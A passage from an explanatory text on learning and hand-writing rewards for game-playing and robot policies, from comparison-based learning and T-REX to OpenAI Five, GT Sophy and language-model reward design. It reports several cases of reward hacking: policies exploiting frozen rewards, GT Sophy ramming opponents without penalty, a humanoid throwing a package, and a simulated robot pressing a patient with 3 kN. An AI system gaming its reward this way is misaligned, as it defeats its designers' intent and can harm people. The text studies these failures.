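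The second cause is that the reward keeps changing. Reinforcement learning estimates how good each situation is from past rewards, but each update to the discriminator makes those estimates outdated.

To reduce overfitting, they trained the discriminator on play from several earlier versions of the policy as well as the current one. They rescaled the reward after each update to keep its average and spread constant. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, and gave the discriminator that list instead of the pixels. Ordinary autoencoders tended to lose small objects such as the ball in Pong, so theirs sorted pixels into a few types of object by brightness.

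The demonstrations were eight games played by an expert program trained on the real score. In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions played about as well as the expert. Most of the improvement came from the extra data for the discriminator, and the autoencoder made no difference. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the expert scored over 400 points, but the learned policies scored only a few. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

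### Comparing two clips

Christiano and colleagues had already tried having a person judge the program's play instead of demonstrating the game. The person watches two clips from the program's games, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network learns a reward that fits these choices while the program trains on that reward. As the program improves, the person compares new clips of its play.

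If R₁ and R₂ are the total learned rewards of the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This resembles the formula of maximum entropy IRL, but the sum in the denominator has two terms instead of one for every possible trajectory. Nobody has to estimate Z or find the best behaviour for each candidate reward. Training minimises the sum of

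−log(probability the model gave to the person's choice)

over all comparisons. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model gives the first clip a probability of 88%. The loss is 0.13 if the person agrees and 2.13 if not, so disagreement pushes the two totals towards each other and beyond.

People also make careless mistakes. If the totals differed by 10, one mistake would add 10 to the loss and could distort the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any one comparison to about 3.

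Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games. Contractors who knew only a sentence or two about each task made 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours per game. The learned reward produced substantial progress on most of the games. When a program made the comparisons using the real score, results on Beam Rider and Pong came close to those from training on the score directly, but results on Breakout and Space Invaders did not. With human judges, the policy did not get past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because clips of a second or two are hard to judge in that game.

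On Enduro, feedback from people worked better than feedback from the program that knew the score. An untrained policy hardly ever passes another car by accident, so the real score gives it little to learn from. The contractors favoured any progress towards passing, which helpfully shaped the reward. The researchers also used about 1,300 comparisons to teach the car to drive level with other cars, a task for which no score exists. The policy managed this much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted it.

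### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are not very informative when the program plays badly. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring rooms full of traps, a beginner almost never scores, so most pairs show two clips of equally poor play. Ibarz and colleagues therefore started with recordings of a few games played by an expert game tester. The program first learned to imitate these recordings, then improved using a reward learned from comparisons. In some runs, they also generated comparisons automatically by labelling clips of the expert as better than clips of the program's early play.

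The table gives average scores on nine games. The learned reward was trained on the automatic comparisons and up to 6,800 others from a program that knew the score. The last column gives scores for the same learning algorithm with the real score as its reward.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | Real score as reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
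| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the program to beat pure imitation on seven games. Without demonstrations, the program made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt its performance because the tester drove fairly poorly and the program kept imitating the tester.

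Seaquest shows a limit of learning from comparisons. The player steers a submarine that must surface for air and can bring divers up for a large bonus. A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so a 10-point clip against an 11-point clip gets the same label as 10 points against 100. The learned reward undervalued the divers, and the submarine stayed down shooting enemies until it ran out of air. The researchers had also hidden the end of the game and replaced it with a small penalty, which made this worse because the extra shooting time was worth more than the penalty.

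### Human judges with other aims

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiments with human judges. The results were similar on most games but clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of the labels were wrong, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge.

The rest of the gap arose because the judges' preferences differed from the score. In Breakout and Pong they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program sometimes did better by letting the ball go past and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which don't affect the score, and the program became passive. Judges also preferred clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant to help, but it often left the program stuck repeating the same fruitless movement.

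These rewards are wrong when judged by the score. But someone may legitimately prefer not to see the character die, and the passive policy partly satisfies that preference. The Breakout and Pong judges have more reason to complain, since presumably none of them wanted the program to miss the ball.

### Reward hacking with a frozen reward

In normal training, the comparisons continue as the policy improves. To test the finished rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took them from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new policies on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies exploited loopholes in the learned reward, which rose sharply while the real score collapsed.

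The reward network learned from clips of one policy's play, and a new policy may try behaviors the first never tried. If the network overrates one of them and is no longer updated, the mistake stays, as with the fixed reward models for robot arms. If judges keep comparing new clips, they soon see the loophole and rate it poorly. Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting reward hacking when the comparisons continued, although the game score sometimes fell temporarily while the learned reward rose.

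Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder case in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. A learned reward that works while it is still being trained can therefore work poorly when stored and reused, which weakens one of the main arguments for learning a reward instead of a policy.

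### Doing better than the demonstrator

Both of these methods need thousands of comparisons during training. T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), needed only 12 recorded games ranked from worst to best. It can learn even when all the recorded games were played badly.

Suppose a player breaks 5, 10 and 20 bricks in three recorded games of Breakout. Maximum entropy IRL with the number of bricks as its feature looks for a reward under which the program breaks about 12 on average, matching the demonstrations. T-REX looks for a reward that gives the third game a higher total than the second, and the second a higher total than the first. One point per brick does this, and it makes a game with 200 bricks worth ten times as much as the best recording. Reinforcement learning with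 that reward therefore favors play far better than the demonstrator's. The ranking also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, because it would give all three games the same total.

T-REX uses the same pairwise loss as Christiano and colleagues. Twelve playthroughs give only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut the playthroughs into thousands of short excerpts and labelled each excerpt from the better playthrough as preferable. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good playthrough can contain bad moments. They also made sure that the excerpt from the better playthrough started no earlier than the one it was compared with, which encourages the learned reward to rise as a game progresses. For Enduro, the method needed nearly complete playthroughs instead of short excerpts.

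The demonstrations came from a program at successive stages of learning. Brown and colleagues ranked them by their real scores, then repeated the experiment with rankings from online workers who compared videos. The table also includes GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, and a form of behavioural cloning that learns from video.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people | Cloning | GAIL |
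| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 88 | 370 |

When the demonstrations were ranked by score, T-REX beat the best one on seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score on four. GAIL did badly even though it was given better demonstrations and the expert's actions, which supports Tucker and colleagues' finding that adversarial methods struggle with Atari.

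These figures somewhat overstate T-REX's performance, since each comes from the best of three training runs, and nobody could pick the best run without seeing the score. The rankings by people are a more realistic test. The workers' majority choices agreed with the real scores on 59% to 88% of pairs across games, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. The effect of mistakes varied by game. T-REX did well on Beam Rider with 37% of the pairs wrong but failed completely on Enduro with 41% wrong.

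The learned reward predicted scores poorly in Q\*bert, even though the result there looks like the method's greatest success. The policy repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that was in none of the demonstrations but happened to earn points. In CoastRunners, a policy that found a similar trick never finished the race.

Rankings leave rewards ambiguous too. If the better games also last longer, a reward for every second of play explains the ranking as well as a reward for points does. Something like this happened in Pong, where T-REX learned a reward that favored long games without a clear winner or loser.

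Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human beginners, again ranked by score. T-REX scored 6,869 on Q\*bert, against 875 for the best beginner, and 20,000 on Video Pinball, against 4,210. It also beat the best beginner at Space Invaders. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,600, and less than half the best beginner's score on Ms. Pac-Man. Those two games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims. Ibarz and colleagues' method did much better on Hero, using far better demonstrations and thousands of comparisons.

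IRL originally meant learning from demonstrations, on the assumption that the recorded behaviour is good. Comparisons and rankings are not demonstrations in this sense, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis include learning from ranked runs in their survey's chapter on IRL, and say that poor demonstrators remain a central concern for the field.

### Multiplayer and open-world games

IRL remains rare in richer games. *Scouting By Reward* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the best-documented recent example, uses it to measure how people play Counter-Strike 2, a team shooting game, not to play the game itself. The researchers worked with the esports club FNATIC. Clubs often want a recruit who plays like a particular star, but ordinary statistics can hide differences in style.

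The researchers used GAIL to train a separate discriminator for each of five professionals. Each discriminator received the game's log of movements, aim and equipment, plus a vision-language model's description of the action in the video. They then froze the discriminators and scored new clips by their average GAIL reward. The system identified the right professional in 84% of 50 anonymous clips, compared with an average of 57% for four of the club's analysts and 20% expected from guessing.

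The evidence is limited. The data set had only about 30 clips of the five players, and the test covered one map. Some weapon decorations remained visible and may have revealed who was playing. The analysts' scores correlated better with the benchmark ranking of clips (0.49) than the system's did (0.39). The study did not test whether the system could find a recruit who would fit the team, which is harder to check than whether it can recognise five known players. GAIL is also an awkward choice for this purpose, because its discriminator becomes useless as a score once the imitation is perfect.

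An earlier study, *Beyond Winning and Losing* (Wang, Sun and Zheng, 2018), modelled reward as a weighted sum, much as driving research does. It used three years of logs from 70,000 players of World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game. The researchers defined players' motives by hand, such as advancement (how fast someone gains levels) and competition (visits to arenas for fighting other players). For each motive, a network estimated from the logs how much each available action would contribute to it in the long run. The researchers then found the weights that made the players' actual choices look closest to optimal. These weights differed considerably between groups of players, so no single reward describes what people want from the game.

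In *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2020) used a learned reward to teach people. Players of their 15-second web game touch targets that appear at random. The researchers inferred rewards from two experienced players and used those rewards to change how many points each target was worth. Some groups of new players then touched more targets than a control group, although nobody had told them that the number of targets touched was the real measure.

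Inferring rewards is harder when several players respond to one another, because a move may be good only against a particular opponent. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give conditions for recovering the rewards in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that both players are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. Experiments are still small. For example, *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) uses a StarCraft battle in which two units fight a stronger one. The expert, a program that knows the true reward, controls one of the two units, and the learner controls the other.

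Game developers who want varied, human-like computer players have reasons to avoid IRL. Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, point out that it needs a lot of recorded play, and that adding a new style often requires retraining from scratch. In their two-against-two game, they describe a style by six numbers, which measure qualities such as aggressiveness and cooperation. Their hand-written reward encourages the program to move its measured behaviour closer to a chosen target. One policy can play many styles without any human data, though it matches targets for cooperation and mobility less accurately than targets for scoring.

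OpenAI researchers used behavioural cloning rather than IRL for Minecraft, although the game seems well suited to IRL because it is an open world with no single goal and hardly any built-in reward. In their Video Pre-Training method, described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they labelled a large collection of gameplay videos with the players' probable key presses and mouse movements, then trained a policy to copy those actions. With that much video, cloning could teach the basic skills that a beginner would almost never discover by chance. The researchers then refined the policy with reinforcement learning. For competitive games such as Dota 2, StarCraft II and Gran Turismo, where winning is easy to define, engineers mostly wrote the rewards themselves.

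## Racing and strategy games: rewards written by engineers and by language models

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the other's main building. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions in April 2019, chose an action about 20,000 times per game. A reward only for winning would have given it little indication of which actions had helped, so its developers wrote a more detailed reward by hand. Writing a reward and revising it after watching the results is the main alternative to IRL. This method has produced champions in several games but becomes much harder when people also care how a program wins.

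### The reward of OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists all 21 terms of the reward. Each team has five characters, called heroes. Some rewards go to all five, and others only to the hero that acted.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Damage to the ancient, as a fraction of its health | 5 | Team |
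| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower (four tiers) | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking the strongest troops | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, which revives a dead hero | 5 | Team |
| Death of the courier that carries items | −2 | Team |
| Death of the hero | −1 | Hero |
| Experience, per point | 0.002 | Hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Hero |
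| Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | Hero |
| Change in mana (magical energy), as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Striking the final blow on a unit | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing a friendly unit to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | Hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Hero |

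Killing an enemy hero has a negative weight to lower the total reward, because the killer also gains a lot of gold and experience, which other terms already count. Health matters more when a hero has little left. If x is the fraction of health remaining, the health term before weighting is (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, so recovering from 0 to 10% adds 0.22, and recovering from 90% to 100% adds 0.05.

The developers also subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's own, so that anything good for one team was bad for the other. Heroes grow much more powerful during a game and collect rewards faster. To stop the late game from dominating, the developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A tower destroyed after 45 minutes therefore counts about a tenth as much as one destroyed at the start.

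They also controlled how far heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average.

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, that hero keeps the full reward when τ = 0, and each of the five gets 0.2 when τ = 1. Early training was fastest with τ = 0 because each hero got clearer feedback on its own play. The developers later raised τ to 1 because they wanted the team to win.

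Berner and colleagues wrote the reward at the start, based on what team members knew about the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. They modelled it loosely on the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, but the guarantee for those bonuses does not apply because, for example, a hero that gains gold and then loses it keeps the reward.

The reward was imperfect. At one stage all five heroes stayed together in one of the three lanes between the bases, which brought short-term gains but gave up the resources in the other two. The penalty for being in the wrong lane was meant to stop this, but it made little difference in a later experiment. A team member also discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero gave a version that won about 55% of its games against the original. The developers think training had not produced this improvement because it left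 the shaped reward about the same.

Such flaws cost some playing strength, but the developers could always check the program against an undisputed goal, winning the game. In a small experiment, they trained a version rewarded only for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but reached 155 on a rating scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. The full program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting abandonment by opponents as a win, although it could play only 17 of the 117 heroes.

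### Extra rewards from StarCraft replays

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, had a much shorter written reward. In this strategy game, two players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other's. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the main reward as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The difficulty was discovering good strategies. A program that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first builds aircraft, because it can't use them well yet, so trial and error discourages it from a strategy that might eventually work better.

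Human players had already found many of these strategies. The researchers first used behavioural cloning to train a policy on 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they penalised the program whenever its action probabilities differed from the cloned policy's. They also picked strategies at random from human games and gave the program extra rewards for following them.

One extra reward compared the program's build order with the first 20 buildings and units in the human's game. It counted the edits needed to turn one list into the other. If the human built a barracks, a refinery and a factory, and the program left out the refinery, the difference would be one edit. Another reward compared which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. Each reward was active only a quarter of the time, and some training had no set strategy, so the program could also develop its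 own strategies.

The researchers tested how much the human data helped, using a simplified set-up with one map and one match-up:

| Use of human games | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

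The last gain, of 140 points, means winning about 69% of games against the version without those rewards. The penalty for departing from the cloned policy helped even more. The final program was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, and it chose its own strategies in those matches.

Vinyals and colleagues chose which parts of a game to compare and took the targets from recordings of human games, much as in motion tracking for humanoid robots. This isn't IRL, because they did not infer what the players wanted. The human games widened the search for ways to win, but the goal still came from the game's rules.

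### The reward of Gran Turismo Sophy

A car race has an equally clear winner, but racers also have to behave acceptably towards one another. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a program that Sony AI built to race against top players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Its reward is a weighted sum, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand, using different ones for each of three tracks.

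| Term | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line; nothing while the car is off course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the course, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | How much the tyres slip and how far the slip is from straight ahead |
| Passing bonus | Distance gained on each nearby opponent; negative if the opponent gains |
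| Any-collision penalty | Every contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | Square of the speed difference when the car hits one in front |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | Collisions that the car probably caused |

The last penalty applied only at Sarthe, the fastest track. There, the researchers also dropped the tyre-slip penalty and used speed instead of speed squared in the off-course penalty.

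Most of these terms address a particular kind of bad driving. The progress reward measures distance along the centre line but doesn't penalise a car for leaving it, so the car can still take the best racing line. The car earns no progress reward while it is off course, which reduces the incentive to cut corners. When the researchers removed the off-course penalty in a test on one track, the share of laps within the boundaries fell from 98% to 90%, and laps became slower.

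Rewarding progress alone did not make the car try to win, because following a fast opponent earned nearly as much reward as overtaking it, without the risk of a crash. The passing bonus corrected this. Because the bonus is symmetrical, a car gains nothing by letting a nearby opponent past and then overtaking it again.

Driving fast was the easy part of racing for GT Sophy to learn. Within a day or two of training, it was faster than 95% of the players in a reference group, and after more than a week it had stopped improving. In July 2021, it beat three of the world's top drivers in time trials, each on a different track, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap.

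### Blame for collisions

Human judges called stewards decide who deserves a penalty after a collision. Their rules are ambiguous, and they consider the circumstances, including how the contact affected each car's race. Small accidental bumps are common and usually acceptable. The program received data from the game on when two cars had touched, but not on whose fault it was.

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several failed attempts to put these judgements into a reward. The first reward penalised every collision, which made the program too cautious. It sometimes braked near opponents or gave way when they approached, and human racers could have exploited this. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers trained a version with a very large penalty, which pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove round the track alone.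 Large collision penalties had a similar effect on simulated cars in driving research.

So they tried to penalise only the collisions that the program caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame, which would have made this part of the reward learned, but people had labelled too few collisions. Instead, they talked to stewards and wrote rules for blame by hand. With every version, the program learned to hit opponents without being penalised.

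Just over a week before the first public races, in an internal test, the program pushed opponents aside and blocked them so aggressively that the testers said it would be disqualified from a real event. The researchers went back to penalising every collision, but only lightly, and added larger penalties for clear offences such as running into the car in front. The light penalty closed the loopholes because it applied to all contact, and the program did not become too cautious around other cars, partly because it had become better at driving close to them.

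The human team won the July races 86 points to 70. GT Sophy received two collision penalties and a warning, compared with one penalty for the humans. The researchers then improved GT Sophy, and it won the October rematch 104 to 52. It still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalty in later tests, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting driving much too unsportsmanlike.

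The same reward could also produce quite different behavior toward other cars, depending on the opponents in training. Cars that had trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, because they had seen too little variety in how opponents drive. Those trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually ended badly, so they kept away and lost. The researchers had to choose the opponents by hand as well. The final reward worked without an accurate definition of blame because the researchers combined a crude penalty with suitable opponents and repeatedly asked people to judge the result.

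### Rewards written by a language model

Since 2023, researchers have automated much of this cycle with language models. Eureka, which appeared that year, used an approach that later systems followed. It gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and the model writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy performs best. It then gives the language model a record of how each part of that reward changed during training and prompts it to write improved versions.

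*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a simulated arm had to press a button. A language model wrote eight rewards, made of terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded in 89% of attempts, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. The best reward became the starting point for the next round.

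The search looks for

best reward = the R that maximises F(policy trained on R),

where F is a score for the finished behaviour. R may contain any helpful hints, and F decides which hints worked. Eureka needs somebody to supply F, usually as a success rate, so anything that F leaves out has no influence on which reward survives.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a simulated humanoid should walk to a package, stand behind it and gently push it to a target. Eureka's humanoid threw the package instead. This counted as success, and the numbers Eureka reports to its language model did not show that the package had been thrown.

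Their system, RDA, divides the instruction into steps and uses a vision-language model to analyze videos of each policy. In one round, RDA detected that the humanoid was leaning its chest on the package instead of using both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the smaller of the two hands' contact measurements, so that pushing without both hands earned nothing.

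| Source of the reward | Tabletop tasks: instructions followed | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: instructions followed | Humanoid tasks: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Both systems did much better than the rewards that came with the tasks, so a language model can help with reward design. RDA's advantage over Eureka is less certain, because another vision-language model judged how well each policy followed its instructions. If such models tend to miss the same faults in a video, RDA would overlook them when revising the reward, and the judge would overlook them when scoring the policy.

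### Automated design for Gran Turismo

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to replace the manual work behind GT Sophy. They gave a language model, GPT-4o, the names and descriptions of the game's variables and this goal: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They had no score F for the search to maximise. Each round went as follows:

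1. The language model writes ten rewards, each a weighted sum of simpler parts.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements, using the score from −1 to 1 that Muslimani and colleagues had devised.
3. The system trains a car on each of the five for a fifth of the usual time.
4. A vision-language model compares every pair of cars, using video and driving data, and the system ranks the cars from these comparisons.
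5. A person watches the best car and writes comments, which go into the next prompt.

After four rounds, the researchers fully trained a car on the final reward. The search before this had used as much training as four full training runs. They tested the cars in four-lap races, starting last behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They disqualified a car if it spent more time touching other cars, or more time off the course, than the worst of five GT Sophy cars. The baseline was a newer GT Sophy, whose reward included penalties for jerky steering and another attempt to work out who caused a collision.

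| | Full system | One reward per round, with human comments | Full system without human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that met the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Runs that beat GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best car's average distance behind the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

A few rounds of comments therefore sometimes produced a reward as good as one that experts had refined over years. But a user who ran the system once would probably get a car worse than GT Sophy, and finding the best of ten runs requires the kind of evaluation that the system is meant to avoid. Contact time is also only a rough measure of sportsmanship, and no stewards judged these races.

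Human comments had the greatest effect on conduct. Without them, seven of the ten cars failed to meet the limits, even though the prompt still asked for good sportsmanship. The vision-language model agreed with human judgements on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% agreement among people, but on only 63% when it had video without driving data. The filter probably contributed little, because Ma and colleagues calculated that it needs about 100 comparisons to be useful and each run produced at most 40.

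The language model was good at choosing the right features but worse at setting their weights. All 200 rewards the researchers analysed included progress, collisions and track boundaries, and 91% included smooth driving. By adjusting only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all of the generated rewards agree almost perfectly with one of the successful rewards. They retrained two cars that had raced poorly, using weights adjusted in this way. One improved, while the other finished in better positions but had more collisions.

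The system also taught cars to race in reverse and to drift as much as possible, each in a single run. People could easily see whether a car was doing either, and the researchers had no existing reward to start from.

### Six methods and 30 design choices

By 2026, researchers had proposed many variations on this cycle, but had tested them with different language models, tasks and amounts of training. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of Edinburgh published *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduces BIRD, a common benchmark for comparing these variations. It covers 21 simulated robot tasks, including moving objects, walking and assisting patients. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies in each search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four.

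A method called REvolve did best overall. It maintains several separate groups of rewards and combines good ones, instead of revising a single winner. The other methods, including Eureka and RDA, had no consistent order. The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training;
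- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

Many choices that sounded sensible, such as giving the model tips on reward design, had no clear benefit. The researchers combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked above all six older ones. They found this combination by trying 24 configurations on four tasks, and the ranking held when they excluded those tasks.

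More rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the ones that people had written for the benchmarks. Over five rounds, the distance between them, measured in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task on the arm benchmark, and rose in ten. A smaller distance did not predict better performance either. Because of this reward ambiguity, a good score doesn't show that the language model has found the reward the designers had in mind.

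### High scores and unnatural behaviour

Two of the benchmark's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the policy completed its task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally. On HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks, they rated 67 learned policies for walking and crawling. Nine of these scored above 75% of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the humanoids flailing wildly as they moved.

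To test whether reinforcement learning had found the strange movements by chance, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The reward for walking combines an upright posture, a speed of one metre per second and low effort. It doesn't require the humanoid to face forwards or step with alternate feet, presumably because anyone who asks for walking takes these things for granted.

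In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this could cause severe pain. The reference reward's terms for contact force did not prevent it.

Two raters are very few, and both knew the purpose of the study. Their ratings correlated less for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83). This weaker agreement matters less for the humanoid result, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The force on the arm came from the simulator, so it does not depend on the raters' opinions. Across all the tasks, only 11 of the 75 clips rated most complete were also rated very unnatural, so many policies did their tasks in a reasonable way.

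A better search would find policies with higher scores, but it would not fix these failures, because it would not favour walking over hopping backwards if both scored equally well. The researchers expect the gap between score and naturalness to grow as methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the goal or the feedback. Having a model watch the videos helps only with visible faults that the model can recognise. In this study, the model's ratings were furthest from the benchmark scores on the best policies, where distinguishing good from very good matters most for the search.

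Demonstrations could supply some of the requirements that a written reward leaves out. For example, a recording of someone walking contains forward-facing steps even if no engineer thought to ask for them. Escontrela and colleagues got a usable gait for a real robot from a few seconds of a dog's movements. The benchmark did not test demonstrations as a source of natural movement, so applying that result here is an inference.

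The researchers did use demonstrations in a weaker way. While developing their methods, they checked whether each proposed reward scored a scripted expert higher than a policy acting at random. The check rejected none of about 600 rewards, and they dropped it. The test was too easy, since a reward that also favours backward hopping could pass it. A discriminator like those trained for legged robots would be more likely to learn the difference between hopping and walking.

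Even then, a video of a carer scratching a patient's arm would not show how much force the carer used. Demonstrations might not have shown how to assign blame for collisions in Gran Turismo either, because polite drivers have few of the collisions that stewards have to judge.

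## Las Vegas cars and long-distance trucks: driving rewards learned from people

A driver in city traffic constantly decides how closely to follow and how hard to brake, but usually can't state a rule for either. Motional, a self-driving car company, learned a reward for these decisions from human driving and tested it on the Las Vegas Strip. Aurora uses a learned reward to drive trucks between American cities. In both systems, one part of the software proposes paths, the learned reward ranks them, and hand-written rules guard against the obviously dangerous ones.

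Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe Motional's planner, DriveIRL, in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to avoid tuning a scoring formula by hand, because a change that improves driving in one situation often makes it worse in another. They used ordinary code for the parts that are easy to specify, such as staying on the road.

### Proposals and a safety filter

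DriveIRL starts with a detailed map, a route, and the position, type and speed of each road user the car has detected. Hand-written code uses these to generate 50 to 150 possible paths, called proposals. Each proposal curves back to the centre of the lane if the car has strayed from it, then follows the route at a constant acceleration. The accelerations range from −5.0 m/s² (hard braking) to a moderate 1.5 m/s². Every proposal follows the route and is physically drivable, so the car doesn't have to learn to steer from the reward.

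A safety filter then removes proposals that could end in a collision. It tests each proposal in a scenario where other vehicles suddenly brake at 3.5 m/s², while the car follows the proposal for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², building up the braking gradually. The filter rejects the proposal if the distance to the road user ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres.

The table shows what these settings imply when the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 10 metres per second.

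| Proposal | Gap needed to pass the filter |
| --- | --- |
| Accelerate at 1.5 m/s² | 35 m |
| Keep the same speed | 21 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 9 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 1.5 m |

If another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 10 metres, the filter rejects keeping the same speed but still allows fairly gentle braking. The car repeats the check each time it replans, so it should always have a way to stop. This guarantee assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than 3.5 m/s², but it could. The car itself can also brake harder than the filter assumes, which leaves some room for error.

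### Scoring a short list

A neural network gives each remaining proposal a reward, and the car follows the one with the highest reward. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the network by maximum entropy IRL, with

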